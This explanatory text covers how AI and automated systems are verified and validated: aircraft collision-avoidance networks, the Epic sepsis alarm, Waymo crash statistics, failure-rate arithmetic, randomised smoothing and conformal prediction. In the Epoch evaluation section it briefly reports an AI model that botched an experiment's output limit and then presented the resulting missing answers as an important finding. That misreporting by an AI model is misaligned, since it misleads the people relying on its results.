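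The rounding slightly changes the networks' inputs, so Bak and Tran replayed these flights on the original networks without rounding. The search usually took less than a minute to find a near-collision that also happened in the replay. In one flight, the aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range but was too slow to get out of the way. In another, more worrying flight, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger.

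None of this contradicts the Reluplex proofs, which still hold but do not add up to collision avoidance.

Bak and Tran then proved a narrower claim, that the system is safe if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof involved checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes. It applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs in flight. The low end of that speed range is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner cruises. When they searched between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found near-collisions again.

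Random simulation was a poor way to find these cases. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, an average of 17 ended in a near-collision when the aircraft stayed at the same height, and an average of 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters, when they were closing vertically. Developers usually judge such systems by whether they reduce the number of near-collisions across many simulations. As Bak and Tran point out, a system can do well by this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. A better verifier would not settle whether that trade-off is acceptable, because that depends on what the system should be required to do.

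### Purposes that nobody can write down

ACAS Xu is an easy case in one respect, because "less than 500 feet apart" is simple to write down. A driverless car must recognise pedestrians, but a single colour image from a 1920 by 1080 camera consists of 6,220,800 numbers, and nobody can say which combinations of them show a pedestrian. A rule in ordinary words also fails. "An upright figure with two legs" leaves out a person in a wheelchair and a child half hidden by a parked car, but includes a man on a poster. Adding "that moves" excludes a stationary poster but still includes one on the side of a moving bus.

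Developers therefore collect photographs and pay people to outline the pedestrians. The labels define the right answer only for those photographs. A network trained on them labels new images using a rule that nobody wrote or can read. The labels also reflect decisions about what counts as a pedestrian, such as whether to include a reflection in a shop window or a cyclist walking their bike. The instructions to the labellers are often the closest thing developers have to a specification.

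Open-ended tasks are hard to specify. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to help with a letter to a landlord. A developer can require the letter to be polite, under 300 words and free of invented laws, and a program or a lawyer can check each requirement. A letter could meet all three requirements and still ruin the tenant's case by admitting something the landlord did not know. Whether a letter helps depends on what the tenant wants and what has already happened. Developers often ask people to rate answers instead, but raters who don't live with the consequences may prefer the letter that reads best.

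The intended purpose is sometimes easier to state for the whole system than for the network alone. "The car does not hit anyone" is clear enough without defining a pedestrian in pixels. To check it, however, engineers must consider the camera, network, brakes and street together, as Bak and Tran did for aircraft. They had equations for how an aircraft turns, but no one has equations for everything that might appear in front of a camera, so most of the evidence has to come from trials.

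### Validation step by step

Validation starts with a statement of the intended use. For the charity with the e-mail agent, "answer donors' e-mails" is too vague to show whether the agent has failed. A better statement might be "answer routine questions about receipts, regular gifts and events, and pass everything else to a person, so that two members of staff can spend their mornings on fundraising". The charity can measure whether the agent does this. An agent that passes every message to the staff would fail, even though it would never leak a record.

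The next step is to define the operating conditions. The charity might limit the agent to messages in English, without attachments, from people already on its mailing list. Driverless car engineers call such limits the operational design domain, which for them covers road types, speeds and weather. Limits are useful only if the system detects and handles cases that fall outside them. Here, software could detect a message in Polish and send it to a person.

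Then the charity needs representative cases. A full year of real messages is better than ones staff make up, because people who invent test cases tend to write clearly and ask one thing at a time. A random sample will contain few of the rare messages that matter most, such as one from a newly bereaved husband or a fraudster, so staff should collect extra examples of these. They should report the extra cases separately, since mixing them in would distort any average. Having two people judge the same replies independently also helps. If they disagree about a third of the replies, the charity does not yet know what it wants, and the agent's results will mean little.

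Tests in the real setting can begin without risk to donors. At first, the agent drafts replies to incoming mail but doesn't send them, while staff answer as usual and compare its drafts with their own replies. Later, staff edit and approve its drafts, and eventually the agent answers one type of question by itself. The trial has to test the staff as well as the software, because someone who approves 200 good drafts a day may stop reading them within a week. The charity would find this out only by deliberately including a few bad drafts.

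Staff can keep checking the agent after release by reading a random sample of replies every month and recording complaints, and they can decide in advance what would make them switch it off. They need to repeat parts of the validation when the supplier updates the model or when the incoming mail changes. After a television appeal, for example, most messages might come from people who have never donated before.

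### Known and unknown scenarios

Carmakers have a standard for finding what their requirements left out. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with harm that occurs when every sensor, computer and brake works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car is safe in them.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
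| Known | Developers confirm by test that the car copes | Developers improve the design or restrict where the car may drive |
| Unknown | The car would cope, though nobody has checked | Developers must find these before an accident does |

Low sun that blinds a camera is a known unsafe scenario until engineers add another sensor or stop the car from driving itself in those conditions. To find unknown unsafe scenarios so that they can address them, developers drive long distances on varied roads, change simulated scenes at random, study accident reports and ask outsiders to think of ways the car could fail. The flight in which the system turned an aircraft back into danger was an unknown unsafe scenario, as far as anyone had reported, until Bak and Tran's search found it.

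A fatal accident in 2018 illustrates such a gap. An Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that its design did not account for people who cross away from a marked crossing. Testing the software against its requirements would probably not have exposed this, because the requirements did not cover such pedestrians.

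Testers can estimate the chance of meeting a new kind of event, even though nobody can count the unknown scenarios. Suppose they have recorded 1,000 unusual events, and 20 of them are of a kind seen only once. By a rule that I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is about 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The rule assumes that the car keeps driving on the same sort of roads, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new event will be. Under ISO 21448, developers must show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but they don't have to eliminate every unknown unsafe scenario.

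### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US medical-records software company, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays.

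The model's area under the curve was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. This figure is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Patient Safety Solutions, a website on medical errors, reports that in the same study the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and raised no alarm in 83% of stays without sepsis. Since 7% of stays involved sepsis, the model caught about 23 cases, missed 47 and raised 158 false alarms per 1,000 stays.

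Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the researchers used diagnostic criteria from two federal health agencies, while Epic's definition depended on the treatment patients received. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but objects that a definition based on billing codes is imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model may therefore have met Epic's requirement quite well, but the hospitals needed a warning before their doctors had noticed the problem.

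Results also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of the first version found areas under the curve ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital trains on its own records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that this training uses Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both suspected infection and failing organs. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several likely reasons for the first version's failure, including its use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alarm at that point adds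 little.

Wong and colleagues compared two versions of a model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The second version raised the live alerts while the first ran silently, so both scored the same patients. The second version performed better at every site, with areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

Each hospital still had plenty to check with the improved version. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Catching that share required a threshold of 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had copied Emory's setting. The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that period. These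 patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alarm caught about 42% of all cases there. The study measured predictions, not survival, so it doesn't show whether the alarms help patients. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### Benchmarks and real work

For general-purpose AI models, benchmark scores often stand in for a specification. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a capability index, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

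The design came from an earlier round in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research planning. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

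*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a round of tests in which researchers marked AI models' work against a list of the qualities they would require from a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The best two models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. This was still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if a person had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities.

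Hong and colleagues argue that benchmarks can mislead partly because designers prefer tasks that are easy to mark and developers sometimes train models for the test. The October models did better on well-defined work, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement. One task dropped out of the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

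Eleven tasks with one attempt each make a small sample, so luck could explain a modest difference between two models. The tasks also come from a single research organisation, so a law firm could easily get a different ranking and would need to run its own trial.

### Is validation only more testing?

A sceptic could fairly say that, in day-to-day practice, none of this differs from ordinary testing. The Michigan researchers ran a model on patient records and counted its mistakes, and Epoch's list of required qualities is itself a kind of specification.

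In verification, the requirement stays fixed and a failure counts against the system. Validation also tests the requirement, so a bad result may mean changing either the requirement or the system. Katz and colleagues kept their networks and accepted that property 2 was wrong. Epic's second version came with both a new model and a new definition of sepsis. If Epic had instead repeated its original test on ten times as many patients, it would have got a more precise estimate of something other than what the hospitals wanted to know.

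Validation still has the limits of testing. It covers only the situations people try, and it needs its own standard, which may also be wrong. The Michigan team's definition of sepsis and Sepsis-3 are both choices. More data can show how the alarm performs under each definition, but doctors still have to decide which patients they want it to find.

A decision about whether a specification matches its purpose can go wrong if the wrong people make it or if they make it too late to change anything. With a hospital alarm system, for example, the nurses who answer the alarms should have a say in what triggers them. Somebody also needs the authority to change a requirement near the end of a project, when changes are expensive. A contract that pays the supplier for meeting the original specification gives the supplier little reason to look for faults in it.

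## What do test results show about a failure rate?

Test results set an upper limit on how often a system is likely to fail. This limit is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so showing that failures happen less than once in a million uses takes about a thousand times as many tests as showing that they happen less than once in a thousand. Engineers can easily run enough tests for common failures, but nobody can run enough for the rarest ones, so engineers also have to rely on other evidence for those.

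### A run without failures

Let p be the probability that a single test fails. If p is the same for every test and the tests are independent, the probability that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The charity's agent leaked nothing on 10,000 test messages. If its true leak rate were 0.1%, a run like that would have a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so the charity can dismiss that rate. If the true rate were 0.01%, the probability would be 37%, so the tests are hardly evidence against it. The upper 95% limit lies between the two, at the rate that gives a clean run a probability of exactly 5%:

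(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the charity's limit of 0.03%. Dividing 3 by a target rate also gives the number of clean tests needed to show that the true rate is below the target. A target of one leak in 100,000 messages needs 300,000 clean tests, or 150 days of the charity's mail. A 99% limit is about 4.6/n, so raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, while a target ten times stricter takes ten times as many.

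### When some tests fail

If k of the n tests fail, the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. A computer solves the equation by trying values of p. Suppose the agent leaks twice in 1,000 tests. At a leak rate of 0.5%, the probabilities of zero, one and two leaks are 0.7%, 3.3% and 8.4%, which add up to about 12%. This total is too high to rule out a leak rate of 0.5%. At a leak rate of 0.63%, the total falls to 5%, so 0.63% is the upper limit.

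| Failures | Upper 95% limit after 1,000 tests | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.47% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.63% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1.05% | 10,500 |
| 10 | 1.69% | 17,000 |

Statisticians call limits of this kind exact, or Clopper–Pearson, limits. For failures per mile or per hour, they use the Poisson distribution, which gives almost the same limits when failures are rare.

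### Estimates, intervals and targets

The charity could report two leaks in 1,000 tests as a single figure of 0.2%, called a point estimate. If the tests had found no leaks, the point estimate would be zero, which nobody should believe. A confidence interval is more informative because it gives both a lower and an upper limit. With a 2.5% chance of error on each side, the interval here runs from 0.02% to 0.72%.

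Checking test results against a target gives a pass or a fail. Suppose the charity decides beforehand that the leak rate must be below 0.5%. If the rate were exactly 0.5%, 1,000 tests would produce at most one leak about 4% of the time, and at most two about 12% of the time. To keep the risk of wrongly passing the agent below 5%, the charity can therefore pass it only if there is at most one leak. An agent with two leaks fails, even though its estimated leak rate of 0.2% is less than half the target. The fail means that the charity lacks enough evidence that the true rate is below 0.5%, though it may be.

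Good systems also often fail small tests. An agent with a true leak rate of 0.2% would pass this test only 41% of the time. With 3,000 tests, the charity could allow up to eight leaks, and the same agent would pass about 85% of the time.

The charity has to set the target and the number of tests in advance. If it reruns the test whenever the agent fails, an agent that leaks at exactly 0.5% has almost a one in five chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Choosing the target after seeing the results is worse, because the results will always meet some target.

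### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this arithmetic to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need to drive them about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had by then driven 1.3 million miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

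It is harder to show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower, a test would need about 5 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would take more than 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the same hundred cars. Over that distance about 99 people would die, compared with 124 at the human rate, and the two numbers are hard to tell apart because both vary by chance. A bigger improvement is easier to detect. By an exact calculation, a fleet with half the human death rate would need roughly 1.8 billion miles.

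These figures treat the human death rate as fixed, but it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A developer could spend decades showing that its cars match a rate that is by then out of date. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until large numbers of them are on the road.

### One failure in a billion hours

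Aircraft have to meet much stricter targets. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan et al., 2025) gives the threshold for large-scale use of aircraft as one failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours without a failure. One copy of the system running around the clock would need about 342,000 years, and a thousand copies would need about 342. If engineers repair the software after a failure, the result is a new program, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

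Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish rates this low. They also considered a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so the failures may not be independent. To confirm that they are, engineers would have to watch for joint failures, which takes as much testing as confirming the low failure rate directly.

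Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They also considered evidence other than testing, including experience with similar products and formal proof, and judged that none of it could close such a large gap. Neither paper denies that a program might be this reliable, but it is difficult to know that it is. Engineers can use special sampling methods to study failures too rare to observe directly, though these methods bring their own assumptions.

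Strigini has also defended Kalra and Paddock's argument. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, he describes it as straightforward statistics for a car that does not change and keeps driving in the same conditions. He accepts its conclusion when the only evidence of safety is the distance driven without an accident. Developers usually have other evidence, such as simulations, inspections and the records of earlier models.

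### Adding earlier evidence

Bayesian statistics combines earlier evidence with test results. It starts from a prior, a distribution that gives a weight to each possible failure rate before the tests. After the tests, it multiplies each weight by the probability of getting the observed results at that failure rate, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

For pass-or-fail tests, the most convenient prior is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). After k failures in n tests it becomes

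Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

With a Beta(1, b) prior, the probability that the failure rate exceeds x is (1 − x)ᵇ. This is also the probability of passing b tests in a row when the failure rate is x, so b acts like a number of tests already passed. Beta(1, 1) gives every rate equal weight. After 1,000 tests without a failure it becomes Beta(1, 1001), so, under this prior, the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.30%. The rule of three also gives 0.30%, but as a confidence limit, which means only that a higher rate would rarely have produced such a good result.

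Suppose that an earlier version of the charity's agent answered mail for a year without a leak, and that the staff count this as equivalent to 2,000 clean tests of the new version. Their prior is Beta(1, 2001). After 1,000 clean tests it becomes Beta(1, 3001), and the 95% limit is 0.10%. Without the earlier evidence, the charity would have needed about 3,000 clean tests to reach the same limit. If one of the 1,000 tests produces a leak, the posterior is Beta(2, 3000) and the limit rises to 0.16%.

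Littlewood and Strigini used similar reasoning to show how little can be predicted from a clean record alone. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the probability that a system with n clean tests will pass the next n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about 50% when n is large. A program that has run for a year without failing, and about which nothing else is known, therefore has only about an even chance of running for another year without failing.

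### The worst prior that fits

Critics object that the result depends mostly on the prior. In the charity's calculation, two-thirds of the evidence is an opinion about how far a record with one version of the agent applies to another. A colleague who thinks the record is worth only 200 tests would get a limit of 0.25% instead of 0.10% from the same results. A supplier who wants to sell the agent has an incentive to count the record as more tests.

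Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2011, reduces the room for this. Engineers state only what they can defend, and the method assumes the least favourable prior that fits it. Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most t, and before testing the engineers are prepared to say only that they have confidence θ that the rate is no higher than a smaller value, ε. The least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly ε, because a system with a lower rate would be even more likely to pass the tests. It puts the rest just above t, because of all the unacceptable systems, those are the likeliest to pass. After n clean tests, the confidence that the system meets the target is at least

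θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − t)ⁿ]

Let the target be 1 in 1,000 and ε be 1 in 10,000. To finish with 95% confidence, engineers need this many clean tests:

| Confidence before testing | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

With 50% confidence, the engineers need slightly more tests than the rule of three requires, so weak prior evidence doesn't help here. But if a developer had strong enough evidence to justify 90% confidence that its cars' death rate was at most a tenth of the human rate, it would need about 76 million miles without a death, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues studied this use of the method in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

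A proof can also serve as prior evidence. If the charity's engineers are 90% sure that the proof about their gateway describes the real machine, they can set ε to zero for the leaks that the proof rules out. But a single such leak would then reduce their confidence to zero, because it would show that the failure rate is not zero. The same happens when ε is above zero, because the least favourable prior after a failure puts all of θ at a rate of zero. Engineers who expect some failures therefore also have to state a lower bound above zero that they are sure of for the failure rate.

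The critics still have a point, since someone has to justify the 90%. The best reply is that omitting the prior leaves other evidence out of the calculation, but people still use that evidence and their own judgement when they make the decision. A stated prior can at least be challenged. This reply is convincing if the figure comes from something outsiders can check, such as how often the same team's earlier products met their targets. It is much weaker for a rate of one failure in a billion hours, where the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. An engineer who starts 90% confident that the true rate is ten times lower than that, and then sees 10,000 hours without a failure, ends up 90.00008% confident.

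### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which began as Google's car project, has produced the best test of these ideas so far. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 183 crashes, compared with 1,024 expected at the benchmark rate. If the benchmark is right, chance variation in the 183 crashes gives a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

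An outside study supports this. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road-safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It finds 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police.

Much depends on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with.

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
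|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate varies fairly little between cities, but the human rate varies more than threefold, so a national average would have been a poor benchmark. Waymo instead uses police records from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

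The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars, which makes it the right comparison for estimating how injuries change when Waymo replaces ordinary driving. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober professional driver needs a different comparison, but Waymo has found no public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers that would support one. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with recent models driven by people. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims, so giving human drivers newer cars would not be enough to eliminate the difference.

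IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, a much smaller reduction than the 90% Waymo reported for injury crashes. The studies count different crashes over different years, so both figures may be right. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers, but the sample was relatively small, so that estimate means little without an interval.

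### Deaths and software updates

The record provides much less evidence about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have killed about three people over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles they required. The national rate is also a rough guide, because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and combines them with serious-injury crashes. It had about three crashes in this combined category, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark, a reduction of 95% with an interval of roughly 85% to 99%. Fatal and serious-injury crashes have similar causes, so this is good reason to expect fewer deaths, though it doesn't measure deaths separately.

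The software also changed while the miles accumulated. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out that the technology may have changed since Waymo recorded many of those miles. Waymo pools data from all its releases because smaller groups would give less certain results. That is reasonable for measuring the overall effect, but it can hide a bad update. If the injury crash rate had been 0.6 per million miles for the first 241 million miles and 1.2 for the last 30 million, the average would still be 0.67, and the increase would not be visible from the total alone. There is no sign that this happened.

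The time needed to show that a new software release is safer than the human benchmark depends on the type of crash. By the rule of three, it takes about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show this for injuries, and about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show it for serious injuries. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it can reach the first total within days and the second within weeks. Showing the same for deaths takes so long that the software will have changed many times by then.

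### The closed lanes

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Sataua reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure, and that another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt, and no car hit anything.

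The 82% figure could not have revealed this problem. It excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison, and it counts only crashes, but these incidents were not crashes. A broader indicator might have missed the problem too. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so 11 incidents in 40 days is about one for every 260,000 rides. A random sample of 10,000 rides would have about a 4% chance of including even one.

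Waymo already knew that its robotaxis could drive into highway construction zones. It issued a recall in June after at least 13 such entries, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but in November California's motor vehicle department cited "recurring incursions", according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). A software update may also have failed to stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing stopped school buses. Federal investigators are examining whether it did, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

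To find out whether a repair has worked, Waymo should count the closures its cars encounter, not the miles they drive. If the cars met 300 different closures and entered none, the rule of three would put the rate of entry below about 1%, provided those closures resembled the ones the cars will meet later. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect this evidence before passengers return. Regulators would still have to decide whether entering one closure in a hundred is acceptable when people may be working inside.

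## Can sampling cover worst cases and very rare failures?

Sampling can cover worst cases and very rare failures to some extent, if testers add an assumption to the test results. Ordinary testing gives no guarantee about any particular input, and a set of n tests usually misses failures much rarer than one in n. Randomised smoothing addresses the lack of guarantees by adding noise from a known distribution to each input. To estimate the rates of rarer failures, researchers sample from a system that fails more often, extrapolate from near-failures, or calculate from a network's weights. All of these methods can support stronger claims than the rule of three allows, but they can also be badly wrong without any visible sign.

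### Randomised smoothing

The verifiers described earlier prove local robustness by working through a network's layers, which becomes harder as networks grow. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a method that only needs to run the network. It builds a "smoothed classifier" from the original one. To classify a photograph, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, runs the original network on each and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

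Suppose the network answers "cat" on a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. The smoothed classifier then keeps answering "cat" for every change to the photograph smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

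The formula works because a small change to the photograph moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap, so the network must still answer "cat" on many of the new copies. The worst case is a network whose "cat" region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. If 99% of the copies fall on the "cat" side, that boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away, a distance of 1.16. After a change of size r, the share of copies on the "cat" side is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). For r = 0.5 this is still 91%, and it falls to half only when r reaches 1.16. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of region does worse, so the formula holds for a network of any size or design.

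R measures straight-line distance, calculated by squaring the change in each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adding the squares and taking the square root. On an image with 150,528 colour values, an R of 1.16 covers changing every value by about three-quarters of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, or changing a single value from black to full brightness. It doesn't cover a small rotation of the photograph, which changes many pixels by a large amount.

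### What a smoothing certificate covers

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower limit from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then 100,000 fresh copies to set an exact confidence limit of the kind described in the previous section. They used fresh copies because reusing the first 100 would favour a class that had been most common by chance. If the limit is not above one half, the method gives no certificate. They chose a confidence of 99.9%, so up to ten in 10,000 attempts to certify a photograph could produce a false certificate on average.

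The number of copies also caps the radius, because the lower limit on p stays below 1 even if the network gives the same answer for every copy.

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower 99.9% limit on p | Certified radius when σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.9999993 | 2.41 |

Increasing the number of copies from 100,000 to 10 million takes a hundred times as much computation but increases the radius by only about a quarter. Adding more noise increases the radius faster, but the network then has to recognise a cat in an image that is almost all noise.

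The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. A much smaller change to the photograph may alter the original network's answer, so a company that certifies the smoothed version but ships the original to save time has no guarantee. The smoothed version takes a lot of computation because it runs the network hundreds or thousands of times on each photograph, and with too few runs the majority vote can be wrong.

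The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and truly normal noise. Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein constructed a classifier for which the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26, although an input 0.8 away changed the answer. Floating-point rounding caused the error, and they published a corrected procedure.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by passing each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, and then through an existing classifier. The theorem stayed the same. The gain came from better networks, which the method can use because it doesn't need to analyse them. Researchers can't add a small amount of noise to a word, so for text they randomly delete or replace words and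 certify against a limited number of edits.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. A hospital might take 999 scans with known diagnoses and score each by how unlikely the network rated the correct diagnosis. It would then find the 900th lowest score and, for each new scan, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than that. If the new scan comes from the same source as the 999, the list contains the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time, however bad the network is, though a bad network produces long lists. But the 90% is an average over new patients and over possible choices of the 999 scans. If 95% of the lists are right for common diseases, which make up nine-tenths of cases, and only 45% are right for rare ones,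 the average is still 90%. If the hospital buys a different scanner, the average may fall below 90%.

### One failure in a million

A failure rate that looks negligible in testing may not be negligible in use. If each query to a language model fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At one failure per million queries, ten million queries produce ten failures on average, and the probability of at least one is 99.995%. A million queries produce one failure on average, but the probability of at least one is only 63%, because some sets of a million contain several failures and others contain none. The failure rate would have to be about one in 195 million or lower to keep the probability of any failure in ten million queries below 5%. Ordinary testing would need some 580 million tests without a failure to show this, by the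 rule of three, which is far more than the ten million queries.

Failures are easier to miss when they cluster than when they occur independently. Suppose that they come in bursts of 1,000 because many people copy the same unusual prompt. The average is still ten failures per ten million queries, but about 99% of ten-million-query periods would have none, and the rest would usually have a thousand. A developer could watch the system for months and wrongly conclude that it never fails.

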